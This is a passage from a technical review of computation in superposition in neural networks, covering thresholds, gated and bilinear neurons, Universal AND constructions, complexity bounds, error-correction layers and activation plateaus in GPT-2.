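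The threshold limits how many features a layer of fixed width can store. When m is very large, a layer that can store m features with the best threshold can store only about the fourth root of m with a midpoint threshold.

All of this assumes random directions, but trained directions are not random. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 sets of directions from trained models. Even with the best linear readout, these sets had average squared interference 0.6 to 20 per cent higher than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The required width grows in proportion to squared interference, so this would be a modest correction. Correlations between features in real data are a larger uncertainty, because features that often occur together may overlap more or less than average. Li and colleagues leave the reliability of learned and correlated directions as an open problem.

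### The Willshaw rule

The question of where to set a threshold is older than research on superposition. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed a model of memory meant to improve on the hologram. In the network now named after Willshaw, units and connections are either on or off. To store an association between an input pattern and an output pattern, the network turns on every connection from an active input unit to an active output unit. At recall, each output unit counts the active inputs that reach it through connections that are on, and it fires if the count reaches a threshold equal to the number of active input units.

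This rule puts the threshold at the highest possible score. If the input is exact, an output unit that belongs to the stored pattern always reaches it, so there are no misses. A false alarm occurs only if other stored patterns have turned on every connection from the active inputs. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* gives the probability of a false alarm in a single neuron as the fraction of connections that are on, raised to the power of the number of active inputs. With 1,000 input units, 10 of them active in each pattern, half of the neuron's connections are on after 69 patterns, and an unfamiliar pattern reaches the threshold about once in a thousand times. After 200 patterns, it does so almost a quarter of the time. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (2015) proves that in a large network, beyond a certain number of stored patterns, the rule accepts almost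 every random pattern as familiar.

Under this rule, if one of the ten active inputs is lost, the count drops to nine and the output unit stays silent. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* describes two remedies for noisy inputs. The threshold can vary with the number of active units in the noisy pattern, or the network can activate only a fixed number of output units, those with the highest sums. Both adjust the threshold to each input. The survey *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (2017) reports experiments in which a fixed threshold did worse than a variable one. A ReLU neuron with a constant bias has a fixed threshold, unless other neurons inhibit it when activity in the layer is high.

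Willshaw's network can set its threshold to the number of active units because it recalls one pattern at a time. A layer in superposition holds several features at once, so the threshold of a neuron reading from it should depend on the number of units that belong to the feature being read. The cat neuron scores 2 for a cat alone, when two units are active. If a lamp is also present, all four units are active, and a threshold of four would silence the cat neuron. False alarms in Willshaw's network come from patterns stored in the connections, whereas in superposition they come from other features that are active at the time.

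### What a high threshold costs

So far, every present feature has had a strength of 1, but a high threshold does more harm when strengths vary. In the layer with 414 dimensions, a feature at half strength has an average score of 0.5 and exceeds a threshold of ⅔ only about one time in seven. If the network must detect every feature of strength α or more, the total margin shrinks from 1 to α, and the required width grows by a factor of 1/α². Detecting features at half strength therefore takes four times the width, about 1,658 dimensions instead of 414. Whether a neuron detects a feature reliably depends on the weakest strength that counts as present. Borobia and colleagues include this minimum strength as a separate quantity in their analysis.

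A strong feature also disturbs other readings more than a weak one does, because the interference variance is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d. One feature at strength 3 contributes as much variance as nine features at strength 1.

In a ReLU neuron, the threshold also shrinks the output. With a threshold of ⅔, a feature at strength 1 produces an output of ⅓, and one at strength 0.8 produces 0.13. A 20 per cent decrease in strength becomes a 60 per cent decrease in output. The next layer can multiply the output by 3 to restore the average at strength 1, but this also triples the noise in the readings of features that are present. With 414 dimensions, the noise grows from about 0.16 to 0.47. The output still reliably shows whether a feature is present, but it is a poor measure of the feature's strength.

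### Comparing nonlinearities

A step function outputs 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so it removes interference on both sides. But its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so it provides no useful gradient for training. ReLU removes interference only below the threshold and preserves differences in strength above it.

Many language models have used smoother functions. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Neither function is exactly zero for negative inputs:

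| Pre-activation | Step | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 | 9 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 | 9 |

A neuron with a pre-activation of −1 has not detected its feature, but with SiLU it still outputs −0.27, more than a third of the size of its output at +1. If the neuron usually sits near −1, the next layer's bias can cancel the constant part of this leak, leaving only the variation. SiLU and GELU are both almost flat near −1, so only 7 or 8 per cent of a small change in interference gets through. But thousands of inactive neurons can leak at once, whereas ReLU would output exactly zero for each of them.

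A network can reduce the leak by using larger weights. If it multiplies the pre-activation by 10 and divides the output by 10, an input of −1 gives an output smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude with either GELU or SiLU, and an input of +1 gives almost exactly 1. This rescaling has no effect with ReLU, but the scale of the weights determines how closely a GELU or SiLU neuron resembles a ReLU neuron. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes the sharpness of SiLU an explicit quantity κ, using the function z/(1 + e^(−κz)). Anyone interpreting a trained network therefore has to check the range of a neuron's pre-activations before treating its negative outputs as zero.

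Squaring suppresses small readings without a threshold. Interference of 0.1 becomes 0.01, while a present feature at strength 1 stays at 1. The squared interference averages k/d, a constant that a bias can remove. Squaring also distorts feature strengths, so a feature at half strength gives only a quarter of the full-strength output. More seriously, it ignores signs. If one unit encodes two features with opposite signs, as in h = f₁ − f₂, either feature alone at strength 1 gives h² = 1. A squaring neuron therefore has the same output for both, while ReLU neurons can separate them.

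### Gated neurons

Most current language models combine two readings in each neuron. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers, and the most widely used variant is SwiGLU, which is found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a single SwiGLU neuron as having two sets of reading weights. One gives a gate reading g and the other a linear reading x, and the neuron outputs

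SiLU(g) · x

If the gate reads one feature and the linear part reads another, their product acts as a graded AND. The output is 0.73 when both features are at strength 1, and 0 when either is absent and there is no interference. A ReLU neuron that adds the readings instead needs a threshold to separate a score of 1 (one feature present) from a score of 2 (both present). The product also responds to weak features. When both are at half strength, the gated neuron outputs 0.16, while a ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1.5 outputs 0.

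A gated neuron, however, does not remove interference from partial matches. Suppose the gate's feature is present and interference gives the linear reading a value of 0.1. The gated neuron then outputs 0.07, whereas the ReLU neuron would output 0. The product makes interference much smaller only when both features are absent, since two readings of 0.1 give about 0.005. A gated neuron gives the next layer more information about strength but a less clean decision than a ReLU neuron, so the better choice depends on which of these the next layer uses.

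When its gate is open, a gated neuron's output takes the sign of the linear reading, so the neuron can pass on both members of an opposite pair with different signs. If the gate and linear readings are both −1, however, the gate produces a small negative value instead of zero. Multiplying this by the negative linear reading gives an output of +0.27, so the neuron responds weakly as though both features were present.

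The gate in a SwiGLU neuron uses SiLU, which keeps growing almost linearly for large positive inputs. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing this part of the curve in trained models made them worse at both model sizes tested. These models therefore rely on the size of the gate value, not only on whether the gate is open, although a model trained from the start with a different gate might not. An analysis that records only whether each gate is open would miss some of what such neurons compute.

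### Bilinear layers and reading from weights

Without the nonlinearity in its gate, a gated neuron becomes bilinear, meaning that its output is the product of two weighted sums. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) points out that such a layer is easier to analyze from its weights because it can be described using only linear operations and a three-dimensional array of numbers. If several features are active, the output is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features, and the weights determine the size of every term. With ReLU, however, the effect of one feature depends on whether the others have pushed the neuron over its threshold.

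*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) uses this property to rewrite a bilinear layer. For any chosen output direction, the layer's contribution exactly equals a weighted sum of squared readings along the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the weights. For instance, a product of two features becomes a difference of two squares, by the identity that Chan uses for ReLU layers. In preliminary experiments on handwritten digits and small language models, Pearce and colleagues could interpret some of these directions. They also fine-tuned the language model TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear variant.

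*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) extends the image experiments to several classification tasks, where a few eigenvectors account for much of the computation. It also reports that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU at language modelling. But an exact decomposition does not by itself identify the features in superposition, because an eigenvector may mix several of them. The eigenvectors for one output are perpendicular, so there can be no more of them than dimensions, while superposed features overlap and outnumber the dimensions.

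These results leave a gap between the theory of superposition and the neurons in current language models. The width requirements of Li and colleagues apply to neurons with a step output. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses ReLU networks, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies conjunctions in a single ReLU layer followed by a linear readout. Elhage and colleagues chose the absolute value as a test of computation in superposition because two ReLU neurons compute it exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 1, the same formula gives 0.68 with GELU and 0.46 with SiLU, instead of the correct value of 1.

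The size of the interference and the margins depend only on the weighted sum, so they carry over unchanged to GELU and SiLU neurons and apply separately to each of the two readings in a gated neuron. Smooth functions generally don't output exactly zero below the threshold, so results that rely on rejected features contributing exactly zero need a new argument. A conjunction computed as a product has no single threshold to which the four width requirements could apply.

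## Reading combinations of features with shared neurons

The four width requirements in the previous section concern the units being read. Li and colleagues allow one reading neuron per conjunction. Each can have the same form as the cat neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are now two on/off features. But m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so detecting every pair takes 19,900 neurons for 200 features and about 50 million for 10,000. Nearly all of these neurons are inactive at any moment. If ten of the 10,000 features are present, only 45 of the 50 million fire.

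A layer can use far fewer neurons if each one responds to many different pairs of features. These neurons are polysemantic, so the next layer has to identify a pair from a group of them, much as the cat neuron identifies a cat from a group of units.

### Eight names on six neurons

Six neurons are enough for a network to decide whether a first name and a last name together name one of eight famous athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. Each first name and each last name has its own input unit.

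We can build the network by hand by giving each athlete a different three-digit binary number. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 stand for a 1 in the first, second and third digit, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 stand for a 0 in the same places. Babe Ruth is 111, so neurons 1, 2 and 3 fire for him. Peyton Manning is 101 (neurons 1, 3 and 5), and Michael Jordan is 000 (neurons 4, 5 and 6). An athlete's codeword is the set of neurons that fire for that athlete.

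Each neuron covers four athletes. It has a weight of 1 on each of their first and last names and a bias of −1, so it fires only if the input contains a first name and a last name from those four. The output is the sum of the six activations plus a bias of −2.5, and a positive result means "famous".

| Input | Neurons that receive both names | Sum of activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.5 |
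| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | none | 0 | −2.5 |

A single neuron doesn't reliably show whether a name belongs to an athlete. Neuron 1 fires for 16 combinations of first and last names, and only four of them are athletes' names. The output is right for all 64 combinations because it requires three neurons to fire, and a neuron fires only if the codewords for both the first and last name include it. Two different athletes' numbers differ in at least one digit, so their codewords share at most two neurons, and the activations for a mixed name sum to at most 2. If the numbers differ in h digits, the output is 0.5 − h. Of the 56 mixed names, 24 give an output of −0.5, 24 give −1.5, and eight give −2.5.

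The six activations also identify the athlete. A neuron with weights of 1 on neurons 1, 3 and 5 and a bias of −2.5 fires for Peyton Manning and for none of the other 63 combinations. None of those three neurons is specific to him, but only his combination activates all three.

For n athletes, the scheme takes 2 log₂ n neurons. Four athletes need four neurons, the same as one neuron each, but 64 athletes need only 12, with an output bias of −5.5. The reading becomes more fragile as this saving grows, because the sum for a famous name gets larger but still exceeds the threshold by only ½. If every activation came out 10 per cent too weak, the network for eight athletes would still recognize all of them (a sum of 2.7 against a threshold of 2.5), but the network for 64 would recognize none (5.4 against 5.5).

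The scheme also depends on receiving exactly one first name and one last name. If Babe, Peyton and Jordan arrive together, neurons 1 and 3 fire for the two first names, and neuron 5 fires for Peyton and Jordan. The output is 0.5, although no two of the three names belong to the same athlete. (A network trained on this task used the hand-built method only in part, as a later section describes.)

### The Universal AND construction

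*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* considers a harder task, called Universal AND. Several features can be present at once, and a single layer must make the conjunction of every pair available to the next one. The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each possible connection has a weight of 1 with probability p and a weight of 0 otherwise.
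2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron is then silent if at most one of its connected features is present. Otherwise it outputs the number present minus 1.
3. To read the conjunction of features i and j, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

About p²d of the d neurons are connected to both features i and j. Each is highly ambiguous on its own, since a neuron connected to 20 features can fire for any of 190 pairs. But the other 18 features differ from one neuron to the next, so i and j are usually the only features the whole group shares.

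All weights are positive or zero, so the reading is never too low. It can be too high because of outsiders, which are active features other than i and j. How much they add depends on the case:

- If i and j are both present, every neuron in the group outputs 1, plus 1 for each outsider connected to it. The average error is p for each outsider.
- If only one of them is present, it uses up the bias. Any connected outsider then makes the neuron fire, and the average error is again p for each outsider.
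- If neither is present, a neuron needs two connected outsiders to fire. With two outsiders, the average error is only p².

The connection probability p therefore has to be small enough that other features rarely connect to the neurons a pair shares, but large enough that every pair shares many neurons. *Mathematical Models* uses p = log² m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴ m shared neurons. For a fixed number of active features, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d when one or both features in the pair are active, and as 1/d when neither is.

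### A layer of 2,000 neurons for 200 features

In a finite example with 200 features, 2,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1, each neuron connects to about 20 features. Each of the 19,900 pairs of features has a group of about 20 neurons connected to both, and each neuron belongs to about 200 groups. The network uses about a tenth of the neurons it would need if each pair had its own. The next table gives the average error in reading one pair.

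| Features present in total | Both of the pair present | One present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

With two features present, a complete pair reads 1 and a half-complete pair reads 0.1 on average. With ten present, they read 1.8 and 0.9. The difference is 0.9 in every row, but both readings rise as more features become active. A threshold of ½ therefore separates the averages in the first two rows but not in the third. Only a threshold between 0.9 and 1 separates them in all three, and with ten features present, many half-complete pairs would still exceed it by chance.

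Some groups also have errors far above the average. Suppose one member of the pair is present together with one outsider. The error is the fraction of the group's neurons that connect to the outsider. For a group of 20, this fraction has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.067, in line with the variance formula that *Compressed Computation* gives for such averaging. An error of 0.5 or more requires at least ten of the 20 neurons to connect to the outsider, which has a probability of about seven in a million. But there are 19,900 pairs, two choices for the member that is present, and 198 possible outsiders, which makes about 7.9 million cases. About 56 of them have an error of at least 0.5.

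That count assumes every group has exactly 20 neurons. With random connections, group sizes vary and small groups fail more often, which raises the expected number to about 440. Doubling the layer to 4,000 neurons lowers it to about 0.1, so at least nine out of ten random layers of that size have no such case. A guarantee for every input therefore requires more neurons than a good average does, about twice as many here, with only two features present and a tolerance of ½.

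A threshold of 0.9 would remove practically all of these false alarms without extra neurons, because a complete pair always reads at least 1. This resembles the Willshaw rule and has the same weakness, because it would miss a complete pair that lost slightly more than a tenth of its strength. It also wouldn't help a later neuron that uses the reading's numerical value.

*Mathematical Models* requires every reading to be within a tolerance ε of the correct 0 or 1, on every input that has no more than the allowed number of features. This is stricter than requiring a workable threshold, because the next layer has to compute with the readings. If a threshold can separate the presence of each of two features from its absence, but with no margin, there may be no layer after which a threshold could separate inputs with both features from the rest.

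### How the width grows

To halve ε, you can halve the connection probability, which halves the average error from each outsider. But then only a quarter as many neurons connect to both features of a pair, so keeping the groups the same size takes four times as many neurons. The required width therefore grows as 1/ε².

The width grows much more slowly with the number of features. If each of the m features has its own input unit and the number present at once is fixed, the layer needs about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, up to a constant factor. This is tiny compared with the number of pairs when m is large enough, but m may have to be very large. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is already about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. One neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹, only 20 times as many, and a tolerance ε of 0.2 would multiply the smaller number by 25 and cancel the saving. For 200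 features, the same formula gives more than 11 million neurons, while the worked example used 4,000. The theorem is therefore a poor estimate of the width of any particular layer, although it does describe how the width grows.

The requirement is stricter if the input features are themselves in superposition. Each neuron must then read its connected features from overlapping directions. It can do so in a single weighted sum, by using the sum of the features' readouts as its weights, but this also adds up their interference. If 200 features have random directions in 100 units and two of them are present, a neuron that reads 20 features receives noise with a standard deviation of

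√(20 × 2/100) = 0.63

One connected feature and two connected features differ by only 1, so the neuron often confuses them.

In a larger layer, each neuron connects to about pm features. With k features present and as many units as neurons, the variance of the noise is about pmk/d. Ignoring logarithms, p is about 1/√d, so the noise stays small only if d grows at least as fast as m^(2/3). The abstract of *Mathematical Models* gives this width for inputs in superposition. The paper's theorem gives a smaller width, about √m/ε², for feature directions designed for the task, and Shi and colleagues report this smaller width. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000, before accounting for constants, logarithms and the tolerance ε.

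The construction extends to larger combinations. To read a conjunction of three features, each neuron needs a bias of −2, and the readout averages the neurons connected to all three. With a connection probability of 0.1, only one neuron in a thousand is connected to a given three features, so a group of 20 such neurons requires a layer of about 20,000. Raising the probability to 0.2 reduces the layer to 2,500 neurons but doubles the average error from each feature outside the combination.

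Readouts for other logical functions are weighted sums of conjunctions and single features. "x₁ or x₂" is x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ AND x₂), and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). One layer can therefore compute any logical circuit of a few steps, but the layer's width grows exponentially with the number of steps. For circuits with many steps, *Mathematical Models* alternates such layers with error-correcting ones (described in the next section). It gives a width of about m^(2/3) for a circuit that handles m features at each step, but Shi and colleagues note that the argument is only a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

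These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The networks in *Compressed Computation* learned a different solution to Universal AND, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

### Storing features and computing new ones

In Universal AND, the task is fixed in advance because the layer has to provide the AND of every pair of features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that must compute a chosen list of m′ conjunctions, such as "cat and lamp" and "car and tree". The same architecture must be able to compute any other list with different weights and biases. The input features share units, and so do the outputs.

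Their lower bound comes from counting. The outputs for m′ pairs of features can appear in m′! orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights and biases. For almost all orders, specifying that setting takes at least about log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. With 10,000 outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 118,000 bits. At eight bits per weight, those bits fill a 122-by-122 matrix, so a network with a single square weight matrix needs at least 122 neurons. In general, if the number of layers and bits per weight are fixed, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′).

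This changes little if the network may be wrong on a tenth of the inputs. Two lists that disagree on more than a fifth of the inputs still need different settings. Among the orders of 10,000 outputs, there is a set of at least 8,000! in which every two disagree this much, and telling them apart takes about 92,000 bits. The result depends on which inputs are used. Adler and Shavit use one input for each pair on the list, with only that pair present. If they had used all pairs of features and the list covered few of them, a network that always returned 0 would be right almost every time.

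Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. For a fixed number of active features, the width needed for storage grows only with the logarithm of the number stored. The next table compares the previous section's storage formula, for ten active features, to the counting bound for one matrix of eight-bit weights.

| Number of features | Approximate width to store them | Minimum width to compute them |
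|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 414 | 122 |
| 1 million | 548 | 1,520 |
| 100 million | 675 | 17,700 |

At 10,000 features, storage requires a wider layer than the minimum for computation. But each hundredfold increase in the number of features adds only about 130 units to the storage width, while it multiplies the minimum width for computation by more than ten. A layer of n neurons can store a number of features exponential in n, but it can compute only on the order of n²/log n.

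Adler and Shavit interpret their bound as a limit on how far anyone can compress a network, for instance by removing weights, without losing some of what it can compute. Shi and colleagues reply that this would require showing that the model's actual task satisfies the bound's assumptions. A trained language model computes one function, which may have a short description. Adler and Shavit discuss how to extend their argument to such models. The same counting would apply if training on differently shuffled versions of a text always produced substantially different functions, but they do not prove that this happens.

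### Why Universal AND can use fewer neurons

Universal AND seems to violate this bound. A million features form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, whose square root is about 700,000, even without the logarithm. But the theorem for inputs in superposition gives a width that grows only as √m, which is 1,000 for a million features before the other factors.

The two results are compatible because the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list in a large family, whereas Universal AND is a single task. Suppose there are 200 features and the order of the outputs does not matter. Specifying which 10,000 of the 19,900 conjunctions to compute takes about 19,900 bits, but computing all of them requires no such specification because there is only one way to choose them all. Random connections are good enough for Universal AND because they don't need to encode which pairs matter.

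A network that uses only some of the conjunctions must still encode which ones it uses. In Universal AND, this information would be in the readouts, since a later layer that needs 10,000 particular pairs must have weights that pick out the right 10,000 groups of neurons. The width of the Universal AND layer doesn't account for those weights, whereas Adler and Shavit count every parameter that determines which outputs the network produces. They also note that an earlier version of Universal AND, with separate units for each input and output, uses fewer neurons than their bound would allow.

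Shi and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the outputs does not explain the difference. Universal AND tolerates an error of ε, while Adler and Shavit construct networks whose answers are exact. But if every reading is within ε of 0 or 1 and ε is less than ½, a threshold of ½ makes the answers exact.

### Output channels

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach their lower bound. If at most two features are present, these networks compute any list of m′ conjunctions exactly, with a constant number of layers and a width on the order of √m′ · log m′. That width is about √(log m′) times the lower bound.

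The simplest version applies when each feature appears in only one conjunction. Each conjunction gets a random set of neurons, called its codeword, and both of its features connect to every neuron in that set. With a bias of −1, those neurons output 1 if both features are present and 0 if only one is. The next layer averages over the codeword, and a threshold removes the small errors from overlaps with other codewords. Adler and Shavit call such a codeword an output channel. In Universal AND, the random subsets are instead input channels, because each feature has its own set of neurons and a pair uses the neurons that the two sets share.

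Output channels use fewer connections. In the layer with 2,000 neurons, Universal AND connects each feature to 200 neurons so that any two features share about 20. With output channels, a feature connects to only 20 neurons and shares all of them with its partner. An unrelated feature then connects to any given one of those neurons with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. If one member of a pair is present with one unrelated feature, the average error falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

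This advantage disappears when a feature is in many conjunctions, because it must connect to the codeword of each. With ten conjunctions, it connects to about 10 per cent of the 2,000 neurons, as in Universal AND. With 100, it connects to 63 per cent and disturbs most other readings whenever it is present. Adler and Shavit therefore sort features by the number of outputs each affects. If two features each affect at most m′^(1/4) outputs, which is ten for a list of 10,000, their conjunction gets an output channel. If both affect more than that, the network uses input channels. Conjunctions of a rarely used feature with a heavily used one need a further division and an extra gate. The gate detects when two heavily used features are present together, which would otherwise swamp the result.

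The construction assumes that at most two features are present at once. To allow up to v, it needs more neurons by a factor on the order of v · 2ᵛ · log m, and v · 2ᵛ rises from 8 for two features to 10,240 for ten. Removing the limit altogether is probably impossible, because it could refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection. The conjecture would be false if a single layer could compute conjunctions of non-sparse features with fewer neurons than outputs by much more than a factor of log m′.

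## Keeping errors small over many layers

An error of 0.1 in a reading does no harm if a threshold is applied immediately. In a deep network, though, the next layer processes any leftover interference as signal. A layer that combines several readings also combines their errors, so a network that reads every feature well at one layer can still produce nonsense ten layers later.

### How an error grows or disappears

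Suppose a layer computes ANDs with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and every input is too high by 0.05. The AND of two present features is then 1.1 instead of 1, and the AND of a present feature and an absent one is 0.1 instead of 0. The error has doubled, and if the next three layers compute ANDs of these outputs, it grows to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. This is the worst case. Errors with random signs partly cancel, so they grow by a factor of about 1.4 per layer.

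A step-like response between the layers stops the growth. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* builds one from two ReLU neurons:

r(x) = 3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔)

The result is 0 for any reading below ⅓ and 1 for any reading above ⅔, and it rises steeply in a straight line in between. The next table shows an AND that should be 0 through two layers, with rounding after each layer and the other feature present in both.

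| Starting error | First AND | Rounded | Second AND | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The second AND no longer doubles the error because rounding has also returned the present feature to exactly 1. Rounding pushes the error towards 0 if the reading is below ½, but turns it into a full-strength false feature if the reading is above ½. Later layers then receive the same input as they would from a present feature, so more rounding only preserves the mistake.

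### Two standards for a readable feature

*Mathematical Models* distinguishes two standards for whether a layer represents a feature. Under the weaker one, linear separability, some weighted sum must score every input with the feature higher than every input without it. Under the stricter one, which Universal AND has to meet, some weighted sum plus a constant must be within ε of the correct 1 or 0 on every input.

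A feature can meet the weaker standard and fall far short of the stricter one. Suppose its reading is between 0 and 0.499 when the feature is absent and between 0.501 and 1 when it is present. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases perfectly. But rescaling can't bring the readings close to 0 and 1, because any factor that widens the gap between the two ranges also widens the ranges by the same proportion.

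The difference matters when a network has to compute with the feature. If two features are each readable to within ⅙, two neurons can compute their AND without any error:

3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4/3) − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5/3)

The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 5/3 when both features are present and at most 4/3 otherwise, so the result is exactly 1 or 0. The next layer can use it as an input to another AND.

Separability gives no such guarantee. *Mathematical Models* states that the AND of two separable features can remain inseparable after any ReLU layer. In its proof sketch's example, the inputs (x₁, x₂) fill a square, and each feature is present when its coordinate is above 0. This example doesn't quite work, because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller coordinate as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when both features are present.

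A small change fixes the example. Let the first feature be present when x₁ > 0, and the second when x₂ ≥ 0. The AND is then absent at (0, 1) but present after any increase in x₁, and present at (1, 0) but absent after any decrease in x₂. Because a ReLU layer's output is continuous, both points must score exactly at the boundary between the two groups, so their scores are equal. But separability requires (1, 0) to score higher.

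This failure occurs only when readings can come arbitrarily close to the boundary. A finite set of inputs always leaves some gap, and the three neurons above preserve it, but the gap may be tiny. For two features with the readings described earlier, the AND again has a gap of only 0.002. Interference of 0.01 in the next layer would obscure it, and weights large enough to widen the gap to 1 would multiply that interference by 500. A feature is usable in further computation only if its margin is larger than the errors that later layers add.

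### Error-correction layers

Rounding each feature separately takes two neurons per feature, which defeats the purpose of superposition. *Mathematical Models* therefore constructs a layer that corrects errors while features share neurons. For m features in d dimensions, with k of them active, it works as follows:

1. Each feature gets a random codeword of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign (+1 or −1) for each neuron.
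2. The layer reads every feature along its old direction and adds the reading, with the appropriate sign, to each neuron in the feature's codeword. A single weight matrix does both.
3. A staircase function, made of eight ReLUs, rounds each neuron's sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.
4. The next layer reads a feature by averaging over its codeword, again with the signs.

Each active feature contributes 1 or −1, so without interference every sum would be a whole number. Rounding therefore removes any error below ⅓. The steps at 2 and −2 allow two active features to share a neuron.

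The limit on this method comes from step 2. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of about m/√(kd) features, and it adds up the small errors in all of their readings. With random directions, each of those errors is about √(k/d), and their signs are random, so the total error in a neuron is about

√(m√k / d^1.5)

For a fixed number of active features, this stays below ⅓ only if m grows no faster than d^1.5, which means the width d must grow at least as fast as m^(2/3).

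In an example layer with a million neurons, two million features and four active features, each codeword has 500 neurons and each neuron belongs to 1,000 codewords. If the incoming readings have errors of 0.004, each neuron's error is about 0.13, and rounding removes nearly all of it. The outgoing errors are about 0.002 and come from codewords that share neurons. If the incoming errors are 0.01, each neuron's error is about 0.32 and often exceeds ⅓, and the outgoing errors grow to about 0.013. So the layer has its own threshold, between 0.004 and 0.01, above which it increases errors instead of reducing them. Even at this width, it can do little better than halve them.

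*Mathematical Models* alternates layers that compute ANDs with correction layers, without which errors could grow exponentially with depth. Suppose a circuit handles m features at each of L steps, where L may be as large as any fixed power of m. A network with 2L layers and a width of about m^(2/3) · k², ignoring logarithms, can reproduce the circuit to within a small error on all but a negligible share of the inputs that activate at most k features at every step. The paper only sketches the proof. The factor k² can also make the network much wider. With ten active features, it raises the width for a million features from 10,000 to a million, which is one unit per feature.

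Errors don't accumulate in Adler and Shavit's networks. Each step recovers exact values before encoding them again for the next, so the networks can be chained to any depth. Adler and Shavit contrast this with an early version of Universal AND, whose errors limited it to a single layer.

Both approaches assume that features are either on or off. A threshold can correct a reading of 0.9 to 1 when the only possible values are 0 and 1, but if features could take values in between, it would also change a true strength of 0.9 to 1. *Mathematical Models* leaves features with continuous values to future work.

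### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

If a language model corrects errors in this way, a small disturbance to its activations should die out in later layers, while a large one should suddenly change the output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small by disturbing its residual stream, the vector of 768 numbers that each layer reads from and adds to.

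Heimersheim and Mendel ran the model on ten-token passages of web text (tokens are words or parts of words). At an early layer, they rotated the last token's activation vector towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, they did the same to artificial vectors drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

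With real activations, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, whereas with artificial ones it began to change immediately. Heimersheim and Mendel call the flat stretch an activation plateau. They suggest that it occurs because a real activation contains on the order of 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000, and a random disturbance spreads a little noise over many of them. This is plausible given their numbers, because if the 100 features are equally strong, a 40-degree rotation changes the reading of a typical inactive feature by only about a quarter of an active feature's strength.

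In a second experiment, rotating towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than rotating towards a random one, as one would expect if the change were concentrated in fewer features. However, Lee (2024) found that the baseline was flawed because computing the direction involved subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying that the flaw may largely explain the difference.

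The plateaus remain, but they don't establish error correction in superposition. In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan, a co-author of *Mathematical Models*, argued that similar results would follow from the model behaving correctly on normal inputs and reading information along particular directions, neither of which requires superposition. Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction was still necessary to explain the results, but agreed that it need not be the kind the theory describes. *Mathematical Models* calls the plateaus "weak evidence".

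*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that stable regions appear to be much larger than the regions within which a ReLU network is exactly linear, which suggests that a plateau is not just one of these linear regions. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) describes a similar pattern along the path from one input's activation to another's, with little change for most of the distance and a sudden shift somewhere in the middle.

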